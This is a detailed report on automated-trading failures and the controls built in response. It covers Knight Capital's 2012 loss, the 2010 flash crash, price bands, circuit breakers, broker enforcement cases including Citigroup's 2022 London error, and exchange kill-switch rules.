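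Knight asked the SEC to let it cancel more of the trades, but the SEC refused. Joyce said he respected the decision but would have liked more flexibility, since "by any definition this was an error" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). The SEC had tightened the rules on cancelling trades after the flash crash of 2010. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that clear rules about which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty (CMS, *SEC*, 2012).

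There was a good case for the refusal, although it was costly for Knight. The firms and investors on the other side of these trades could not know that Knight had made a mistake, and many would have traded again assuming they owned the shares or had sold them. Cancelling a purchase after the buyer has resold the shares leaves that buyer short. Cancelling more trades would also have moved much of the loss from Knight, which caused it, to those who happened to trade with it. Schapiro later said the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

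### Rescue, merger and penalty

Large customers, including Citigroup, Fidelity and Vanguard, sent their orders elsewhere on 2 August. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press (*Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged in a notice that the loss of confidence and cash could have put it out of business.

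Emergency financing kept Knight open on Friday, 3 August. The following Monday, six investors provided $400 million. They were Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Financial and TD Ameritrade, according to A-Team Insight. In return they received preferred shares that they could convert at $1.50 each into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company, which left existing shareholders with about a quarter. Knight also temporarily handed its market-making role on the New York Stock Exchange to Getco, a rival high-speed trading firm.

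Knight's customers came back slowly. Its trading volume fell by just over a third in August, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). In its third-quarter results, the firm reported that its market share had substantially recovered and that it would have made a small profit without the trading loss, related expenses and some write-downs.

In November 2012, Getco offered to buy Knight, and Virtu Financial, another high-speed trading firm, was preparing a rival bid. Associated Press' *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer* (2012) reports that Knight's shares rose to $3.40 on the news, still far below their price of about $13.50 earlier in the year. Knight and Getco combined on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

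The new company therefore owned Knight's brokerage when the brokerage settled with the SEC that October. The brokerage accepted a censure and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC found that it had broken the rules "willfully", which in securities law means that a firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to fix their controls.

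The settlement also required the brokerage to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers and responded to incidents. The consultant had to examine whether capital thresholds could automatically stop orders before they reached the market. The brokerage could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but it had to follow the recommendations if the two could not agree.

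## Crashes caused by many programs at once, and trading pauses

A check at one firm could have stopped Knight's faulty router. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed because many firms' programs, each working as its owners intended, reacted to one another. The largest seller that afternoon meant to sell, could afford to, and sold at market prices, so there was no reason for a broker's pre-trade controls to reject its orders.

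### From the first sale to the recovery

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint staff report on the crash in September 2010. Traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner.

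At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades in Chicago. The regulators did not name the company, but Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

The company used an algorithm that was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price and time into account.

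A rule based on volume can feed on itself. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, the algorithm sells S, and fast traders then resell each of those contracts k times among themselves. Total volume is B + (1 + k) × S, so the algorithm settles at the rate where

S = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k) × S)

If B is 20,000 and nobody resells, S is about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold five times, S rises to about 3,900, although no new buyer has appeared. With more than ten resales per contract, the equation has no solution, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until its order runs out.

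At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others and sold SPY or individual shares against them, which spread the selling to the stock market.

At 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling the contracts they had bought. Over the next three minutes they reduced their position by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increased their position by only about 200. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato. By then the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

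By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when stop orders, which become live once the price reaches a set level, are about to trigger one another and move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to climb. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling afterward, so more than half of its sale took place after the low.

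The pause in Chicago did not apply to shares, and the worst disruption to share trading came after it. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after an extreme price move, because it might mean their data were wrong. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, most of the buyers left the market. Some of the remaining orders were "stub quotes", placeholders at prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote. Shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

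### How the fast traders behaved

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined every regular-hours trade in the June 2010 E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the buying and selling accounts. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, since nobody in that market has an official role. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold all day but held little. On average, an intermediary's end-of-day position was at most 5% of its trading volume that day, and its holdings stayed close to that position from minute to minute.

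| Class | How the study identified it |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries that traded most often |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, about 190 a day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Net purchases or sales of at least 15% of the account's own volume that day |
| Small Traders | Fewer than 10 contracts that day |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including arbitrageurs between markets |

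The study fixed the first two classes using only the three days before the crash, so an account could not drop out of its class by behaving differently on 6 May. It then estimated how each class's holdings moved with the price, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ × Δy(t−1) + δ × y(t−1) + Σ β(i) × Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y is the number of contracts the class holds, Δy is the change in that number over one second, and Δp is the change in price. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20, and ε is the error term. The coefficients β show whether the class buys or sells as the price moves.

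High Frequency Traders bought in the same seconds that the price rose and sold when it fell. Market Makers did the opposite, as textbooks describe. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed significantly, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change while prices fell.

High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and Market Makers never more than 1,500, so neither class could absorb much of the sale. During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, and Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference.

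The study also found signs of sniping. Before the crash, High Frequency Traders normally accounted for 34% of the buying that hit the best offer. Their share was 58% of the last 100 contracts before the offer price rose, but only 15% of the first 100 after it rose.

High-frequency traders can do harm without changing their behaviour, though this result is sometimes cited in their defence. A firm that sells its holdings within seconds passes the risk to someone else. This works on an ordinary day, but it adds to the selling when nobody will take the risk. A 2010 draft of the study concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. The published version claims only a statistical relationship. The study's data include trades but not unfilled or cancelled orders, so they cannot show who withdrew quotes. They also don't cover the shares that traded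 at absurd prices.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators attributed the fall in the futures to a large, careless sale in a thin market. This explains why the futures fell when they did, but it explains less well why a seller that supplied at most about a tenth of the volume had such a large effect. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange made this objection at the time and pointed out that the sale was an ordinary hedge.

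Nanex, the market data firm that later analysed Knight's trades, argued that the fund company never sent orders that would trade immediately, so other firms must have pushed the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the company's own trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately, as Kirilenko and colleagues note. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, which would explain why buyers from the stock market stopped stepping in to buy.

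A third group, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, found that buying and selling had become abnormally lopsided in the hours before the crash, which would explain why intermediaries were ready to leave the market. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that the group's measure of this imbalance peaked after the crash, so they disputed its value as a warning.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so other traders saw heavy supply that did not exist. On 6 May 2010, these orders were worth up to $200 million and made up more than a fifth of the sell side of the book. He pleaded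 guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

The CFTC said Sarao's orders contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. The orders may have weakened the market, but he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin analysed the exchange's message data and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

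Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence supports him. The sale best explains the fall in futures, though it had that effect only because the market was already short of buyers. The one-cent trades happened because traders had withdrawn their quotes, and theories about the fund company or Sarao cannot explain those trades on their own.

### Price bands for single stocks

In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes, and they later extended the pauses to other stocks. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes. These first pauses began only after a trade had happened at a bad price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy market.

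Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced them from April 2013, forbids the bad trade. All exchanges must reject trades outside a moving price band:

lower band = reference price × (1 − p)

upper band = reference price × (1 + p)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%, and at most once every 30 seconds. For stocks above $3, the band percentage p is 5% for large companies and some funds and 10% for the rest. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

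If a large company's shares have averaged $40, the bands are $38 and $42. During a wave of selling, an order to sell at $37.50 cannot trade at that price. When the best offer reaches $38, a 15-second clock starts. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within that time, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, then reopens trading with an auction.

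If the price drifts down instead, the bands move down once the average is at least 1% below $40. An average of $39.70 leaves them unchanged, but an average of $39.20 moves them to $37.24 and $41.16.

By a rough calculation, a stock with a 5% band reaches its lower limit when its price falls steadily by about 2% a minute. If trades arrive evenly, the five-minute average is close to the price two and a half minutes ago, which at that rate is about 5% above the current price. The E-mini fell at a little over 1% a minute during its worst four and a half minutes on 6 May, so a stock that merely followed the index down would probably have stayed inside its bands, but the bands would have prevented Accenture from trading at a cent.

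### Halts for the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the whole market falls sharply. US exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. They were not triggered in the flash crash. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell slightly less than that. After 2:30 p.m., a 10% fall would not have halted trading anyway.

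The current market-wide circuit breakers took effect in 2013 and measure the S&P 500 against its previous close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Under these rules the flash crash would have caused a halt, since the index was down more than 8% at its lowest.

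The new breakers went unused until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the 7% threshold stopped the market four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below its level at the halt. These further falls do not mean the halts failed, because investors had real news to absorb and a halt can only give them time to do it. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The halt on 16 March is harder to defend, since it came one second after the opening, before many stocks had traded.

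Critics worry about a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before trading stops. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that it found no significant sign of this in March 2020 and that the halts had worked as intended. The group was judging its own members' system and had only four halts to study, but I know of no reason in the price record to reject its view.

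No daily fall in the S&P 500 since then has reached 7%. The index lost 4.36% on 5 November 2026, its largest fall since April 2025, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026).

### When pauses spread the trouble

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US stocks opened far below their previous close. SEC staff counted 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds. Exchange-traded funds were affected most. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% at its lowest, while the index was down only about 5%.

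The pauses made this worse. Market makers use arbitrage to keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it owns. When some of those shares had paused or not yet opened, market makers could neither value the fund nor hedge a purchase of it, so they cut back their trading. The fund's price then fell to the limit of its own band, and the fund paused too. Some funds reopened at a poor price, which became the centre of the new bands, and soon paused again as the price began to recover. Exchanges later changed the rules so that a pause continues while buy and sell orders remain badly unbalanced, and no exchange resumes trading before the one that lists the stock.

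China's experience in January 2016 is the best evidence for a magnet effect. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell immediately. On 7 January the trading day lasted less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the breaker that night.

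South Korea has used its pauses far more often. If its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% and stays down by at least that much for a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and a ten-minute auction follows. A second halt comes at 15%, and the market closes at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A milder measure called a sidecar temporarily restricts program trading when futures prices move sharply. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports 43 KOSPI sidecars by 30 July 2026, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Prices often kept falling after a sidecar until the circuit breaker halted trading.

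Both measures took effect on the morning of 28 July. The year's eighth circuit breaker came the next day, amid doubts about technology companies' spending on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Another followed on 6 November, the morning after the large US fall (The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). The counts reflect how volatile the market was, but they don't measure how much further it would have fallen without the pauses. Still, they make it hard to believe that briefly restricting programs can stop a fall when investors themselves want to sell.

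A false price can also affect a market that the pause does not cover. On 28 July, a trade in a single share of the chipmaker SK hynix lowered its price by the 30% daily limit before normal hours on Nextrade, a Korean alternative trading platform. A cryptocurrency derivatives exchange abroad used that price to value its own SK hynix contracts and forcibly closed customer positions worth about 83 billion won, according to 龙 in *SK海力士盘前一度跌停30%，Nextrade宣布将引入波动熔断机制*. On 6 August, trading in 11 shares caused a similar fall, but a two-minute auction followed and the price ended up only 3% or 4% down.

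The auction on 6 August still came after the bad trade. The first US single-stock pauses had the same weakness. Nextrade announced a rule, starting on 14 September, that would hold the auction before the trade whenever an order's price was 10% or more away from the previous close.

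## How the rule has worked: penalties, recurring faults and measured effects

The market access rule is supposed to stop the worst orders at the broker, before they reach an exchange, where price bands and halts apply. By late 2026 the full rule had been in force for 15 years. No US broker has lost as much to a runaway program since Knight did, but regulators have kept finding brokers whose controls could not have stopped such a program.

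### Four brokers after Knight

In October 2012, a customer of Rochdale Securities, a small broker, ordered 1,625 Apple shares. The trader who handled the order bought a thousand times as many, hoping to profit from the company's results that evening. He sent much of the order through Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk, where Rochdale had a daily limit of $200 million. The desk raised the limit to $500 million and then to $750 million without properly checking why Rochdale needed the increases. Apple's shares fell, and Rochdale lost about $5 million and went out of business. In 2014, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay the SEC $4 million.

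Wedbush Securities let customers' traders, many of them abroad, send orders under its identifier and gave the customers much of the control over the risk settings. The SEC had written the rule to end this kind of arrangement. In November 2014, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $2.44 million. It had earlier told the SEC that the technology needed to comply would cost more than $2 million. A broker that worried only about the fine and expected to be caught less than half the time would have saved money by not complying.

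Goldman Sachs had a software fault more like Knight's. On 20 August 2013, a new program turned contingent options orders, which were not yet meant for the market, into live orders and priced them all at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour before the opening. Staff violated the firm's policy by lifting the circuit breakers that should have stopped the orders. The exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which helped keep Goldman's loss to $38 million. Knight had asked for similar relief and got very little. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty in 2015.

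Merrill Lynch set its limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about three months of trading. The SEC found that erroneous orders from Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and in 2016 the firm agreed to pay $12.5 million.

Only Wedbush's business resembled the naked access that had worried the SEC in 2010. The other three brokers had limits, but their staff had set them too high or stopped them from blocking orders.

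### One click past 711 warnings

The fullest account of staff overriding a control comes from London, where brokers have duties similar to those in the US rule. Two British regulators investigated an error that Citigroup's London broker made on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers that morning in detail. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms, goes back to 2018.

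A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. It was a bank holiday in Britain, and a tool for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. A unit cost $7,684.40, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

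The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the value could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

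| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. Its controls had stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken basket, but it still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. It would have sold far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

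One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that limit and the intended one about a seventieth of it, so even a much higher or lower limit would have stopped the error without blocking the intended trade. Citigroup did not install the block for its London desk until 11 days after the error.

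Citigroup in London had a hard block on the value of each company's shares within a basket, set at $2 billion. That was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was worth about $166,000, so the block was too high to catch a small slip. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million within three days. It also had a hard block on orders that were too large for a stock's usual daily volume, but this applied only to orders sent without an algorithm. The FCA found that this block would have stopped every order in the basket if it had also applied to orders sent through an algorithm.

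Like the pop-up, the staff monitoring the trading failed to stop the orders. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders because it was busy calling other desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had noticed it and cancelled the orders.

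### What Citigroup already knew

Citigroup shares the blame with the trader because it had good reason to expect that its traders would click past warnings. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and the PRA wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. That November, another trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about limit prices and later explained that traders saw it often.

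Between January 2020 and February 2021, the bank's traders also made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to a size limit in a system that quotes prices to clients. None of the changes had the required committee approval, and the traders did not know they needed it.

A fault at Citigroup in May 2021 was closer to Knight's, because in both cases a change to one part of the order router had disabled a safeguard elsewhere and nobody had noticed for months. That January, Citigroup had switched off one of its router's checks, which another system already performed. Because of a bug, this also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. When a client's order in one stock went wrong in May, the router produced about 600 child orders a second and had created 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff,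 who had received no alert because the alert depended on a check that was off.

### Fines, losses and revenue

The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the London desks that used the faulty order system, going back to May 2013, when New York got the block that London lacked. That came to £480.8 million. The FCA took 15% for a serious breach, then cut the result by 45%, mainly for repairs, cooperation and the other regulator's coming penalty, and by another 30% because Citigroup settled early:

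£480.8 million × 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.70 ≈ £27.8 million

The PRA fined Citigroup another £33.9 million. The two fines were worth about $78 million at the time.

| Firm | Its own loss | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | $461 million | $12 million | 3% |
| Goldman Sachs | $38 million | $7 million | 18% |
| Citigroup, London | $48 million | about $78 million | about 160% |

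The American penalties were small compared with the losses and even smaller compared with the firms' income. Goldman's penalty was less than two hours' worth of its 2015 net revenue. The small penalties may not matter much in these three cases, because the firm that made the mistake also bore the loss, and the threat of another such loss is a reason to fix the controls.

Penalties matter more when a broker's failures harm others, because a broker that weighed only its own losses would spend too little on preventing them. Morgan Stanley raised the limit, but Rochdale was the firm that went out of business. Merrill's bad orders moved prices for everyone trading those stocks, and its penalty works out at about $830,000 for each disruption the SEC counted. A fine based on revenue, like the FCA's, is harder to treat as a small cost of doing business, although the two British fines together came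 to only 13% of what the desks had earned over the nine years.

Penalties are also a poor guide to how common bad controls are. Regulators usually learn of a weak limit after an accident, so a broker with equally weak limits but no accident may never be penalized.

### What inspectors still find

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, routinely inspects its members, including some of those luckier brokers, and publishes a list of the faults it finds. Most of the findings on the market access rule in the 2026 edition, published in December 2025 as FINRA (2025), would have been familiar ten years earlier.

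| Fault in the FINRA list | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business | Merrill Lynch, 2012–14 |
| Limits raised during the day without approval, a written reason or a return to the old level | Morgan Stanley, 2012 |
| Price checks that leave out certain types of order | Knight, 2012 |
| Controls that the broker itself does not direct | Wedbush, 2011–13 |

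Some brokers' price checks exempted closing-auction orders or market makers' orders that automatically follow the best quote. A firm might do this because such orders often have prices an ordinary check would reject. But a faulty program can send them too, and Knight's price control had a similar gap.

Some brokers used risk tools from exchanges without understanding how they worked, and some let the exchange or trading system choose the limits. Other brokers ran several separate control systems and never added up the results, so a customer could send a normal number of messages through each connection but far too many in total.

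Some firms had no list of the systems, limits or functions that their annual reviews covered, so nobody could show what the chief executive's yearly certificate was based on.

For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written steps for releasing held orders, a recorded reason for each release, and a separate review of those reasons by a supervisor. Citigroup's pop-up required none of this. A trader who has to type a reason for overriding a warning about a single order will probably look at the order. Typing 646 reasons would have been impractical, so a trader would have had to stop and find out what was wrong.

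FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault, and it repeats findings from earlier years if it still finds them. The list is therefore good evidence that the faults have persisted, but it can't show whether they are becoming less common.

### What happened to the cost of trading

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that some fast trading disappeared under the rule and that trading became cheaper for everyone else, a further benefit that had little to do with safety.

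The study covers 120 US stocks, a third of them large, a third medium and a third small, from October 2011 to January 2012. In the middle of that period, on 30 November, brokers had to begin checking orders against credit and capital thresholds. For stock i on day t, the researchers estimated

outcome(i,t) = a(i) + trend(t) + β × POST(t) + controls(i,t) + error(i,t)

Here a(i) is a constant for each stock, and POST is 0 before 30 November and 1 from then on. The controls are the stock's price, its volatility and, for most outcomes, its turnover. The coefficient β measures how much the outcome changed when the checks began, after allowing for everything else in the equation. These are the main results in the study's *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"*, with the changes in quotes and trades converted from logarithms:

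| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of quotes | −24% |
| Number of trades | −15% |
| Price move against the market maker in the five seconds after a trade | −0.005% of the price |
| Effective spread | −0.004% of the price |
| What the market maker keeps after that price move | no clear change |

The effective spread measures what a trader pays compared with the midpoint between the best bid and offer. It averaged about 0.067% of the price and fell by roughly 6%, or 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. Market makers lost less to price moves and kept no more of what they earned, so they passed the whole saving on to the people they traded with.

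Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to less sniping. The share of trades that hit a new best quote between 100 and 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by about two percentage points. Market makers on Nasdaq also became slightly more likely to change or cancel a quote within a few milliseconds of a trade on another exchange.

In the model by Budish, Cramton and Shim, slowing all messages equally would leave the spread unchanged. But a credit check slows new orders and need not slow cancellations, because cancelling an order can't add to anyone's exposure. The rule may therefore have worked like the speed bump that Cboe EDGA later proposed.

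Many other things changed in those four months, including the mood of the market, which was calming down after a bad autumn in Europe. The researchers tested several alternative explanations:

- They ran the same test around 30 November 2012, when no rule changed, and found no significant drop in price moves against market makers. A yearly pattern is therefore an unlikely cause.
- They compared 80 of the smaller US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States. Quotes fell by about 27% and trades by about 16% relative to the Canadian stocks, and estimated spreads fell too.
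- They looked at 14 July 2011, when brokers had to comply with most of the rule. Price moves against market makers did not fall.

The July result is hard to explain if the study is a test of the ban on naked access, since brokers had to take control of their customers' checks on that date. It makes more sense if the benefit came from the delay that the credit checks added in November. If so, the benefit may have shrunk since, because faster checks would have given the snipers most of their speed back.

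The estimated size of the effect is also less certain than the small standard errors suggest, though its direction seems fairly secure. Every US stock came under the rule on the same day, so the study uses Canadian firms for comparison. They are a reasonable substitute, but the study had only daily data for them and could not match the largest US companies. *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a blog post by the broker Themis Trading, quotes an earlier paper on the ban that put the fall in effective spreads at 9.6%.

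None of this shows whether the rule prevents disasters, because the delay would have been the same whether a broker's threshold was well chosen or a hundred times too high. Knight was breaking the rule throughout the study's four months, and its router failed six months later.

### Fourteen years without another Knight

A long gap between disasters is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose losses as large as Knight's happened at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

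P(none) = e^(−rT)

About 14.3 years separate Knight's loss in August 2012 from December 2026. If losses on that scale happened once every 20 years on average, a gap this long would occur about half the time, and at one every ten years, about a quarter of the time. The record makes a much higher rate unlikely, since at one every five years the chance of such a gap falls to about 6%. But nobody has shown that the rate was that high before the rule. MF Global's loss in 2008 was less than a third of Knight's, and Knight failed after the rule was in force. A count of disasters before and after the rule would therefore make it look useless or harmful, but drawing that conclusion would be as unreasonable as treating the quiet years since Knight as proof that the rule works.

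The rule was not the only thing that changed, either. Every broker had watched Knight nearly go bankrupt, and price bands arrived in 2013.

The near misses are more informative because they show where each faulty order stopped. Programs and people went on producing huge mistaken orders after 2012. At Goldman, staff lifted the circuit breakers and the orders went out. At Citigroup, the trader overrode the soft blocks with a single click, but hard blocks that no trader could override stopped $248 billion in orders. This is good evidence that hard limits work when a broker has them and sets them sensibly, but the inspections show that some brokers still do not.

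Brokers' systems probably already record the erroneous orders that hard blocks reject, each of which is a small test of the rule. Regulators could learn much more about the risk of another failure like Knight's from the number and size of these orders each year than from another ten years without such a failure.

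## Rules for software testing, kill switches and exchange systems

An order limit can reject a faulty program's next order, but it doesn't remove the program's earlier orders from the book or keep untested software out of the market. The SEC held a roundtable on both problems on 2 October 2012, two months after Knight's failure. Nearly everyone there supported kill switches, which immediately cancel a trader's open orders and block new ones, but they disagreed on how to build them, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA.

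### What sets off a kill switch

Four days before the meeting, the Industry Working Group (2012), made up of exchanges, brokers and trading firms, wrote to the SEC that existing safeguards had missed Knight's failure because they were triggered by prices. The group proposed that each exchange track every member's exposure and disconnect any member that exceeded a preset limit.

To measure exposure, the exchange would take the member's net position in each stock and add up the sizes, whether the member had bought or sold short:

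exposure = Σ |value bought − value sold|

In the group's example, a firm buys 100 shares of a $10 stock and sells 40 of them, which leaves a long position of $600. It also sells short 100 shares of a $5 stock and buys back 20, which leaves a short position of $400. Its exposure is the sum of the two, $1,000, whereas subtracting the short position from the long one would give only $200. The same subtraction would have reduced Knight's exposure from $6.65 billion to about $350 million, because its long and short positions were nearly equal.

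The exchange would send automatic alerts as a member approached its limit. The member could then find the reason and, if appropriate, raise the limit. If the member exceeded the limit, the exchange would cut its connection and restore it only after an authorized person at the firm had confirmed by voice that trading could resume.

An exchange cannot see a member's trades elsewhere, however, so its limit has to leave room for positions that the member offsets on other exchanges. A faulty router that uses ten exchanges could reach the limit on each one before all ten had cut it off. The group suggested that exchanges could warn one another confidentially, and that the industry study a control at the central clearing house, which settles trades from every exchange. But some firms sent their trades to the clearing house late in the day. In 2006 the clearing house had asked the SEC for permission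 to require trades in near real time, and six years later the request was still under review.

The roundtable also divided over whether a person or a computer should trigger the kill switch. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade warned that automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because they can malfunction like any other software, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). Other speakers wanted several warning levels and time to explain before anyone cut off their trading. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. Knight's failure supports an automatic trigger at some level, since its staff had 45 minutes to stop the router by hand but did not know which system to stop.

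### What the switch cancels and who can press it

The New York Stock Exchange filed its first version in December 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with Rule 7.19, which the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) describes. A trading firm can set a daily limit on the total value of its purchases, sales and open orders. The limit is gross, so a market maker that buys $10 million of stock and sells it again uses up $20 million of its limit. The firm chooses in advance how the exchange will respond to a breach.

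| Setting | New orders | Orders already in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | The exchange accepts them | They stay |
| Block only | The exchange rejects them | They stay unless the firm cancels them |
| Cancel and block | The exchange rejects them | The exchange cancels all except those meant only for an auction |

Unlike these automatic actions, the kill switch works only when someone triggers it. That person can cancel auction orders, cancel all other open orders, block new ones, or do all three. The trading firm can use the switch and can authorize the clearing firm that guarantees its trades to use it too. When the two firms set different limits, the exchange applies the stricter one. The trading firm can also agree not to resume trading without the clearing firm's consent.

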